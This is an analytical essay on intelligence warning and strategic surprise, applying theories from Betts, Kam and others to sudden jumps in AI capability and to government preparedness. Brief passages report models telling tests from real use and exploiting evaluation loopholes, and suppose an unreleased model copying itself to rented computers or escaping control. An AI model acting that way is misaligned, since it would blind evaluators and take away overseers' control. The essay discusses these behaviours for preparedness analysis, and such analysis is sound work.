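More sensitive alarms would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. A false alarm can weaken the people who took it seriously, a less obvious harm that Betts learned about from Handel. Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, had taken the threat of war seriously in May 1973. When no attack came, he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who had predicted peace. In October he was right to worry, but the false alarm had weakened his position and he could not persuade his colleagues.

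Sometimes the remedy for one failure would have made another worse. A US Senate committee criticized leaders for reading the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, a habit that contributed to the American intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974. Betts noted that the failure in the October War was largely the reverse, because officials had trusted finished assessments that war was unlikely and disregarded raw reports that contradicted them.

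### Leaders and their advisers

Betts wrote that collectors had "seldom" made the most crucial mistakes and analysts only "occasionally." He put most of the blame on the decision makers who used their work. Leaders can ignore a correct report because it threatens a policy they support, and no change to an intelligence agency can make them listen. He thought it would help if leaders understood their own biases, but he doubted they had time to reflect on them. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff, a job he held briefly, Betts had never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

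Trujillo uses Betts's theory to explain the attacks of September 11, 2001. President Clinton, President Bush and their senior advisers knew that Osama bin Laden was dangerous. A briefing on August 6, 2001, described likely targets and methods. Yet the cabinet did not meet to consider a new policy toward al-Qaeda until September 4. In late 1999, by contrast, defenses against plots timed for the new millennium had succeeded during a government-wide alert.

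Betts later gave more weight to intelligence collection. Dujmovic (2007), in a review of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts thought the main intelligence failure before September 11 was collecting too little unambiguous information. Betts still held that leaders failed more often than intelligence services. These views are compatible, because leaders can do too little about an enemy they know is dangerous while their spies fail to find out when and where it will attack.

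Betts argued in a 1980 article, *Surprise Despite Warning*, that victims of sudden attacks usually have some warning, but their political leaders disbelieve it or put off responding. Their disbelief is sometimes reasonable, because war is rare even between enemies. Gat quotes Zeira, the Israeli intelligence chief in 1973, who compared a red parrot that predicts war every day with a blue one that always predicts peace. After the blue parrot has been right for thousands of days, most people will trust it.

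Betts repeated a story that shows the weakness of that reasoning. A retired British official supposedly said that worried colleagues had predicted war every year from 1903 to 1950, and that he had contradicted them each time and been wrong only twice. He was right about 96 percent of the time but missed both world wars.

### Why safeguards fail

Kam also concluded that surprise was inevitable. He thought the failure started with the individual analyst's mistakes. Colleagues, superiors and political leaders could in principle correct those mistakes, but they all influence one another, so these safeguards tend to fail together.

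Suppose an analyst's mistaken estimate has to pass a supervisor, an agency chief and a prime minister, each of whom has an even chance of noticing the mistake. If they judge independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If they all share the assumption behind it and repeat one another's reasoning, they all miss it about half the time, and adding a fourth reviewer with the same assumption would hardly help.

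This suggests that a safeguard should bring in people who do not share the agency's beliefs. They are hard to find in an organization that has discussed the same enemy for years. Outsiders are more likely to question its assumptions but also more likely to misunderstand the evidence, and a chief who disagrees with them can use their ignorance as a reason not to listen.

Kam nevertheless recommended that intelligence agencies encourage openness and warn on less certain evidence. The second recommendation would have the drawbacks that Betts described, so it makes most sense when the response is cheap. Barnea gives the example of the early hours of October 7, 2023, when Israeli officers thought a Hamas attack was unlikely. He argues that they should also have considered how bad an attack would be and ordered an alert at dawn. An alert would have cost far less than calling up the reserves.

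### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call surprise inevitable may be making any of three claims:

- Some surprises will always occur.
- No reform can make them less frequent.
- Nobody could have avoided a particular surprise.

Betts and Kam make a strong case that some surprises will always occur, even with a very good warning system. Analysts will never have perfect evidence, leaders will never have unlimited time, and opponents will keep trying to deceive them.

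Even if surprise is inevitable, reform may still help, and Betts thought it could. Trujillo quotes him as saying that "marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error." Dujmovic similarly describes him as later expecting small improvements rather than radical ones.

A small improvement can be valuable but hard to see. Suppose a country has a 5 percent chance of a major surprise each year, and a reform halves that chance. Over 30 years, the expected number of surprises falls from 1.5 to 0.75, but the chance of at least one falls only from 79 to 53 percent. A critic could probably still point to a surprise after the reform and say that nothing had changed.

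Supporters of the reform would also have trouble proving their case. The country has a 47 percent chance of going 30 years without a major surprise if the reform works and a 21 percent chance if it does nothing, so even 30 quiet years would be weak evidence that it worked. Major surprises are too rare for any one country's record to settle the debate, which helps explain why it has lasted so long.

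Barnea argues that Israel cannot know whether reform would work because it has hardly tried any, whereas the United States has carried out dozens of significant intelligence reforms since 1947. But he offers no evidence that the American reforms made surprises rarer, and the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons both came after many of those reforms. The Israeli reforms that never took hold also support Betts's point about decay, since a government may be unable to sustain a reform even if it would work.

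A claim that a particular surprise was unavoidable needs evidence from that case. The claim is most plausible for the timing of the Soviet bomb, because the Americans had almost no access to the program. They could still have given a wider range of dates and taken the calcium shipments more seriously. At Pearl Harbor, analysts probably could not have worked out the date and target from the available evidence, but the Army could have moved ammunition to its guns. In 1973 several Israeli analysts correctly expected war before their government did, so that war was foreseeable.

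### Attacks that someone stopped

Dahl's book is useful because it compares failures with successes. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, he rejected the common explanations that surprise happens because noise hides the important warnings or because officials lack the imagination to connect scattered clues. Officials who prevented an attack usually had precise intelligence about it and leaders willing to act.

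Dahl found that before conventional military attacks, the harder task was persuading leaders to accept what intelligence officers told them. This was also a problem before terrorist attacks, such as the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of September 11, but a lack of specific intelligence mattered about as much. In 1993, the FBI had an informant among a group plotting to attack New York landmarks and arrested the plotters before they could act.

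This is good evidence against the view that no reform can reduce surprise. If precise intelligence and receptive leaders help, governments can reduce surprise by recruiting more informants and building better relationships between intelligence officers and the people they advise. The evidence is weaker against Betts, who already thought that unreceptive leaders were the main problem and doubted that anyone could reform them.

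Hindsight may also exaggerate the difference between the successes and failures. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* points out that whether a warning is ambiguous is a subjective judgment. Once the police have arrested the plotters, the informant's report looks precise and the officials who believed it look receptive, but officials who believed a similar report about a plot that never existed would look gullible. To test Dahl's theory properly, researchers would have to rate the warnings and the leaders without knowing what happened next. They would also need to include false alarms, in which leaders received a specific warning, acted on it and found no threat.

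Precise intelligence also tends to come late. Marwan's final report in 1973 was specific, and Israel's leaders acted on it, but they had less than ten hours before the attack. Agencies may not look for precise intelligence unless an earlier, vaguer warning has persuaded them that a threat exists. Dahl is therefore probably right about what stops an attack in its last stages, but Wohlstetter's concern with expectations still matters earlier, when agencies decide what to look for.

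Sometimes a vague warning is enough. Barnea writes that the Mossad predicted the Shah of Iran's 1979 fall a year in advance, although it surprised the United States. Israel used the time to stockpile oil. It did not need to know the date, because extra oil would be useful whenever the supply stopped.

### Degrees of failure

Ikani proposes grading three parts of the warning process separately (analysis, communication and political reception), each on a five-level scale from full success to complete failure. The debate over inevitability often assumes instead that a warning as a whole either succeeds or fails. She used 23 public records to try the method on British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and European Union warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Performance on the three parts often differed within the same case.

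Improving one part of the warning process can harm another. An agency that sends warnings faster gives its analysts less time to check them. Analysts who simplify their findings to persuade a busy minister may leave out important doubts. The table suggests how three of the cases discussed earlier might score on Ikani's scale.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
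| V-2, summer 1943 | Moderate: the rocket was real, but the weight was badly wrong | Near success | Near success |
| October War, before the last night | Significant failure | Significant failure: leaders did not hear most analysts' doubts | Moderate: Israel reinforced the Golan |
| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Near success | Near success | Moderate: officials were alarmed but slow to organize |

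Another evaluator could reasonably raise or lower several of these grades. The method also has no rule for combining them into an overall score, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to spend more on spies or on briefing ministers. And it still relies on hindsight. Ikani allows leaders to reject a warning on its merits without counting that as a failure, but an evaluator who knows that the attack happened will find it hard to accept that the leaders had good reasons.

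Even so, grading a warning is more useful than just judging that it failed. After the October War, a reformer who concluded only that Israeli warning had failed might have overlooked the tanks Israel had sent to the Golan because of intelligence about Syria's army. Grades can also show improvement when surprises still happen. An agency that gives two days' notice of an attack has done better than one that gives ten hours, even if both attacks shock people.

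### Recovering quickly

Meir Finkel, an Israeli army officer, argues in *On Flexibility* that because prediction is difficult, armies should rely less on forecasting an enemy's new weapons and put more effort into recovering from them. *Overcoming the Effects of Surprise Attack* (Laaneste, 2020), a thesis for a US Army college, starts from the same premise, that no warning system can rule out surprise.

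Finkel thinks that recovery from surprise depends on choices an army makes before the war. Its doctrine should not rely on a single way of fighting, and its units should have a mix of versatile weapons. Commanders need the freedom to improvise, and the army needs a quick way to pass on what its soldiers learn. The British lacked some of this flexibility when German antiaircraft guns began destroying their tanks in North Africa. The Germans did better in 1943, after British bombers dropped metal strips that blinded German radar. Within weeks, German fighter pilots were relying more on their eyes, looking for bombers by the light of fires and searchlights.

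Flexibility can help an army cope even with a surprise that nobody imagined, which is a great advantage over a system of indicators. But the army must survive the first blow. Gat therefore wants Israel to keep enough forces ready to prevent a total catastrophe, without trying to stay on full alert. Recovery also does little for people already killed, and some weapons, like the V-2, leave little room for improvisation.

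Recovery cannot entirely replace prediction either. A mixture of tanks, infantry and artillery helps against a new antitank missile but not against a new disease, so planners must have some idea of what might go wrong, though they often don't need to know when. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest that governments prepare now for quantum computers that can break today's encryption. Officials could work out which of their old secrets would do the most harm if an adversary who had stored the encrypted messages could read them. This would be useful whether the computers arrive in three years or fifteen.

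### AI as a tool for analysts

Langan Riekhof and Lin also want warning analysts to use AI. They think it could generate more scenarios, run war games repeatedly, and find common themes in the results, doing in minutes what takes people days or months. It could also help analysts scan scientific papers, patents and commercial activity.

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, is more skeptical. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) argues that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but will not eliminate strategic surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin do not claim otherwise, so the disagreement is about how much the tools can help. The answer depends on which part of the warning process is failing.

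AI cannot analyze information that nobody has collected. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, cites the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The United States sent no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles there, partly because the Soviets had never done so before. Brenner thinks an AI system trained on the past would tend to make the same mistake. Opponents can also feed it false information, and AI makes convincing fakes cheaper to produce.

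His point about training is only partly persuasive. AI systems trained on existing mathematics have since proved theorems nobody had proved before, so learning from the past does not limit them to repeating it. But mathematicians can check a proof, while analysts have no comparable way to check a prediction of what a foreign leader will decide. Brenner adds that governments react to one another's moves, unlike the weather, which does not change when people prepare for it.

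AI looks most promising for recognition, the step that failed most often in the cases above. It could help with this step without having to predict the future with certainty. In 1947, a system could have flagged the mismatch between how much calcium the Soviets were obtaining and how little uranium they were thought to have, and listed the assumptions that might be wrong. In late 2024, it could have read every DeepSeek paper and explained to an official with no technical training what to expect.

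People would still have to take the results of AI-run war games seriously. Brenner says that in 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the scenario too improbable. With modern AI, a junior officer could run the game overnight without their help, but the senior officers could dismiss the result for the same reason. Running ten thousand scenarios might even make it easier to dismiss, since most would never happen and the important one would be hard to pick out.

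Widespread use of AI could also make false confirmation more common. If five agencies give the same reports to the same model, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to five. Brenner expects governments to use many competing systems that disagree, and he thinks a consensus among them would make surprise more likely.

He also expects a future machine with humanlike abilities to have biases and to defend them persuasively. Leaders might then dismiss human analysts who disagreed with the machine, much as Israeli chiefs dismissed junior officers in 1973. An agency could reduce this risk by asking its analysts to record their estimates before seeing the machine's. It could then score both with the Brier method that Mandel and Barnes used. Within a few years, the agency would have a good idea of whether AI improved its routine forecasts, but it would need much longer to learn whether AI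 helped with rare surprises.

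## What the theory predicts for sudden AI advances

Wohlstetter, Betts, Handel and Kam based their theories mostly on surprise attacks, but the theories also imply predictions about jumps in AI capability. The table compares five of these predictions with the three AI cases of 2025 and 2026.

| Prediction | What would refute it | R1 | Mathematics | Cybersecurity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
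| Evidence of a jump will exist but be scattered | Jumps usually come without earlier evidence, or one organization holds nearly all of it | Supported | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| People will read new evidence as confirming the trend they expect | Most people promptly revise forecasts that the evidence contradicts | Supported | Supported | Mixed | Supported |
| False alarms will lower belief in later warnings | People believe the next warning just as readily | No evidence | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
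| People will foresee a jump better than its date | Forecast dates are usually about right, or forecasters had ruled out most of the jumps | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Response will fail more often than detection | Most failures happen before officials recognize the threat | Mixed | Contradicted | Supported | Mixed |

This is a weak test, because anyone who writes the predictions down in December 2026 already knows how the cases turned out. A stronger test would be to record the predictions now and check them against models released in 2027.

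The evidence about R1 was spread among papers, price lists and trial models that few officials looked at, much as Wohlstetter would have expected. The other two cases fit her theory less well. Contest scores and AISI's tests were public, but the most revealing evidence came from unreleased models, and their developers held nearly all of it. Officials could not have worked out what Mythos Preview could do unless Anthropic told them.

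People did tend to fit new evidence into their existing expectations. Observers of China kept assuming it was years behind while DeepSeek published one strong model after another. In the year before AI produced a Millennium Prize solution, Metaculus users moved their predicted date for one further into the future. But people's expectations differed from the measured trend, which predicted at least as well as the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. In cybersecurity, senior American officials changed their minds quickly once they heard about Mythos Preview, although AISI's rising scores had apparently not alarmed them.

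Nobody measured belief before and after a false alarm in any of these cases. OpenAI's mistaken claim about Erdős problems probably made mathematicians cautious for some months, until computer-checked proofs arrived. Years of marketing hype made some security specialists doubt Mythos Preview, yet the government took the warning seriously. False alarms may do less lasting damage when people can check the next claim themselves.

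The experts surveyed in 2025 thought AI would probably solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but not by 2027. They foresaw the advance much better than its date. Surveys about AI in general show how unstable such dates are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Still, the prediction that experts will foresee an advance better than its date is easy to satisfy, because far more outcomes fit a forecast that something will eventually happen than one that it will happen by a specific date.

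Only the cybersecurity case clearly supports Betts's view that response is the main problem. In mathematics, most forecasters did not recognize what was coming, and no agency had an obvious duty to respond. Chorev and Predd (2025) offer some support from outside AI in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argue that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces could take. But foreseeing a force is much easier than detecting a particular attack, so these examples do not show that detection succeeded.

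### Where the theory fits badly

An attacker picks the moment of an attack and tries to hide it. A sudden advance in AI may involve no such person, and DeepSeek even published its methods. Something like deception can still occur. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if the company hides nothing.

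An AI company may not know what a new model can do until someone tries it on the right task, so even a spy with access to every file might not find out. By contrast, Jones could learn the V-2's weight from wreckage and documents because German engineers already knew it.

Writing about military research in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) say that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer could discover. When answers are easy to check, many attempts can make up for poor odds. If each attempt to break a code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A rival could go from one attempt to 10,000 by buying computing time, without building a better model. Generous and his coauthors conclude that the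 government must run large-scale experiments with AI agents itself. Laboratories like theirs would benefit from that policy, but the argument does not depend on who does the work.

Private companies hold much of the best evidence. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. The CIA's remedy was to return to aggressive spying. That could help with Chinese companies, but the leading developers in 2026 were American, and the government mostly depended on them to volunteer information.

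AI gives forecasters more chances to practice than war does. A country may suffer one Pearl Harbor in a century, but leading AI companies release new models several times a year. An office that made 20 forecasts a month about the next releases would soon have hundreds to score, enough to learn whether it was overconfident. Sarma and colleagues found that AI forecasters still lack such a record. Practice on ordinary releases may also teach an office little about the rare release that breaks the pattern.

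Finally, there may be no sudden jump to warn about. If each model is slightly better than the last, AI could become dangerous gradually, as in Wohlstetter's "slow Pearl Harbors."

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities," which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that on some tasks, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, and then their scores rise steeply. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities might appear this way too.

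In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit independently has a 50 percent chance of being right, the model scores 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. Someone who counted correct digits would see steady improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging easy and hard tasks can also create an apparent threshold.

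Scoring does not explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls below a tipping point, even when they used continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that different scoring removes some of the reported jumps, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal workings during a single training run.

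The prompt can also affect which abilities a test reveals. Lu and colleagues attributed the supposed emergent abilities partly to models' growing skill at learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, an evaluator who provides no examples may miss an ability that a user finds easily.

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers call any ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Such an ability can grow smoothly and still surprise everyone if nobody thought to test for it.

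A smooth rise in the underlying score does not make an ability less dangerous. A hacker who completes 31 of 32 steps has not broken in, so a pass-or-fail test is often the better measure of harm, though a smooth score gives earlier warning.

Recent work suggests two ways to predict when a model will gain an ability, both with serious limits. If Du and colleagues are right, a developer could watch for the loss at which an ability appears. But developers usually find that loss by seeing a model cross it, so this would help the second company to reach an ability more than the first. Researchers also look inside models for changes that come before a change in behavior, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as an open question which changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Both methods are easiest for the developer, who can follow a model throughout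 its training.

Forecasts that extend past trends can fail completely when a new method arrives. Generous and his coauthors cite a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, contestants would not have matched AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind AI system that solved most of the problem within a few years, until the 2070s. Similarly, researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable materials a year when AI identified nearly 400,000, or about 160 years' worth.

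Extending trends worked better in the 2022 forecasting tournament, perhaps because large language models produced both the earlier progress and the later results. An analyst who extends a trend should therefore also ask whether another method could replace the one driving it.

Forecasts of AI as a whole remain too wide for a government to rule out much. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have real predictive value, but note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically.

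### Triggers, indicators and response planning

Wohlstetter advised preparing a range of responses before the evidence is clear. Three current proposals differ on how much a government should decide in advance.

The strictest way to prepare for a sudden advance is to set automatic triggers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the "if-then commitments" that leading AI developers have adopted voluntarily. A developer names a dangerous ability and the safety measure it will take if a model gains that ability. This settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when the ability will appear, which is the hardest thing to foresee.

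People may disagree about whether a model has reached a developer's threshold. Developers have published quite different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has reached one. Chance also affects test results. If the threshold is a score of 50 percent on a test of 100 tasks, a model that can do 48 percent of all such tasks has a 38 percent chance of reaching it, while one that can do 52 percent has a 31 percent chance of falling short. Competition also weakens developers' promises. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

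Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires." AI systems had already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. They propose following indicators in five areas: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for national security. Officials would have to reconsider their assumptions after certain results, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research, and would then decide how to respond.

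This avoids committing a government to a foolish response, but it also lets officials reconsider indefinitely and do nothing. Aaronson similarly complained about people who keep choosing more distant warning signs. Evidence from earlier milestones is also ambiguous. Governments had not promised to act if AI passed a professional examination, so their inaction when it did does not show that such promises would fail.

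The RAND study, written in early 2026, described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. That description was soon out of date. Then Mythos Preview did change policy. A security executive quoted by CPO Magazine said it had hastened the administration's return to examining models before release, though without new legal authority. A single milestone may have a large effect if it threatens something officials already want to protect, such as banks.

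Mengesha and colleagues would start with the response instead. They note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet preparations for it did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Officials would have to know who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, and whether it had the legal power to shut the computers down.

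The proposal covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. The scenarios within each kind vary, for example in whether someone intends the harm. Raters judge whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether anything could replace it, whether officials could improvise it in time, and what harm it might do to others.

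In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried, including one that favors actions with little downside. A government could therefore begin with these two before it agrees on an AI forecast. The rankings are only illustrative because the team members assigned the ratings themselves, at most two per capability.

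An agency can use the method to work out what to prepare but, as its inventors acknowledge, not when to act. It would work best alongside indicators. Response planning would ensure that the agency had the staff and legal powers to act, and regular assessment would help it decide when to use them.

### A report that nobody can confirm

Suppose an engineer at a leading AI company tells an official that an unreleased model can do the work of a million excellent programmers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced such a model. Here the company has announced nothing, and the engineer is the only source.

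The prior is 2 percent, as in the earlier warning office example. The official thinks this engineer is ten times as likely to make such a report if the model exists as if it does not, which raises the probability that it exists to 17 percent. The following figures are also invented. Each cost ratio is the harm a response would prevent if the report is true, divided by the response's cost if the report is false. A response is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1 divided by (1 + the ratio).

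| Response | Cost ratio | Worthwhile above | At 17 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap: question the company, ask evaluators to test the model, look for a second source | 200 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Moderate: have banks, hospitals and utilities speed up software repairs and add security staff | 15 | 6% | Yes |
| Costly: order the company to stop using the model and take vulnerable services offline | 1 | 50% | No |

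The small and moderate responses are sensible even though the engineer's report is probably wrong, so the official does not have to decide whether to believe it. The small response is worthwhile even at the prior probability of 2 percent, so the government should ask companies about their internal models every month, without waiting for a tip.

The cheap response also produces evidence that could change the other decisions.

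| What happens next | Likelihood ratio | New probability | Worthwhile responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests support the report | 20 | 80% | All three |
| The company refuses to answer | 2 | 29% | Cheap and moderate |
| A newspaper repeats the same engineer's claim | 1 | 17% | Cheap and moderate |
| Tests find nothing, but the model may have recognized them as tests | 0.5 | 9% | Cheap and moderate |
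| Tests find nothing, and evaluators trust the result | 0.2 | 4% | Cheap only |

Ordering a shutdown is the response that depends most on judgment. An official who thought a shutdown would prevent five times as much harm as a mistaken one would cause should order it once the probability that it is needed reaches just under 17 percent. The first report is already enough to raise the probability that high. Such orders can also have wider effects than intended, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic did in June 2026.

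Time could also change the answer. If tests would take two weeks and the model could cause harm within days, waiting for the results adds a risk that the table leaves out. Officials can also take the cheap steps quietly, so if the engineer is wrong, few people will have heard an alarm and the next warning should lose little credibility.

### Who would give the warning now

Several new arrangements could help a government learn about a capability jump. They serve different links of the warning chain.

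| Source of warning | Main links served | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI | Collection and recognition | The companies set the terms of access |
| Government testing institutes | Recognition and belief | Testing is mostly voluntary and tied to a model's release |
| US–China incident channel | Communication between governments | It covers incidents and was still under development in November |
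| US task force | Communication within government, and possibly response | It has announced no new rules |

The embedded evaluators are the most likely to learn of an internal model early. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, each with its own scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. A delay could matter a great deal if a warning is useful for only a few weeks. These evaluators cover just two companies, and a surprise could come from another.

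Government testers have less continuous access, but officials may trust their results more than a company's claims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already voluntarily submitted models to CAISI, the American testing center, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump's June 2026 order expanded this work to include a review before release and, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), classified tests run by the National Security Agency. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing instead.

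A review before release may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one in the engineer's report. As happened with Magic in 1941, classification could also keep results from people who need them, such as a hospital's security staff. The June order also calls for a clearinghouse to share information about software flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The clearinghouse could give defenders some of what they need without revealing the classified tests.

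The channel between the United States and China has a narrower purpose. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a line for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They were still developing the line as of November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and began attacking American computers, Beijing could use the line to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The line is much less likely to reveal a capability jump, since neither government has a reason to tell its rival about a valuable secret advance. The other side might not believe even a truthful message. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim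 and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust as one of the main obstacles.

The American task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, could connect warning to action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards). Like the channel with China, this system is mainly for reporting incidents, so a company with a model far above trend might have nothing to report if nothing had gone wrong yet.

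The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risks, including risks to cybersecurity and essential services. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the task force will consult the operators of those services, who would have to carry out much of any response. The task force has until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.
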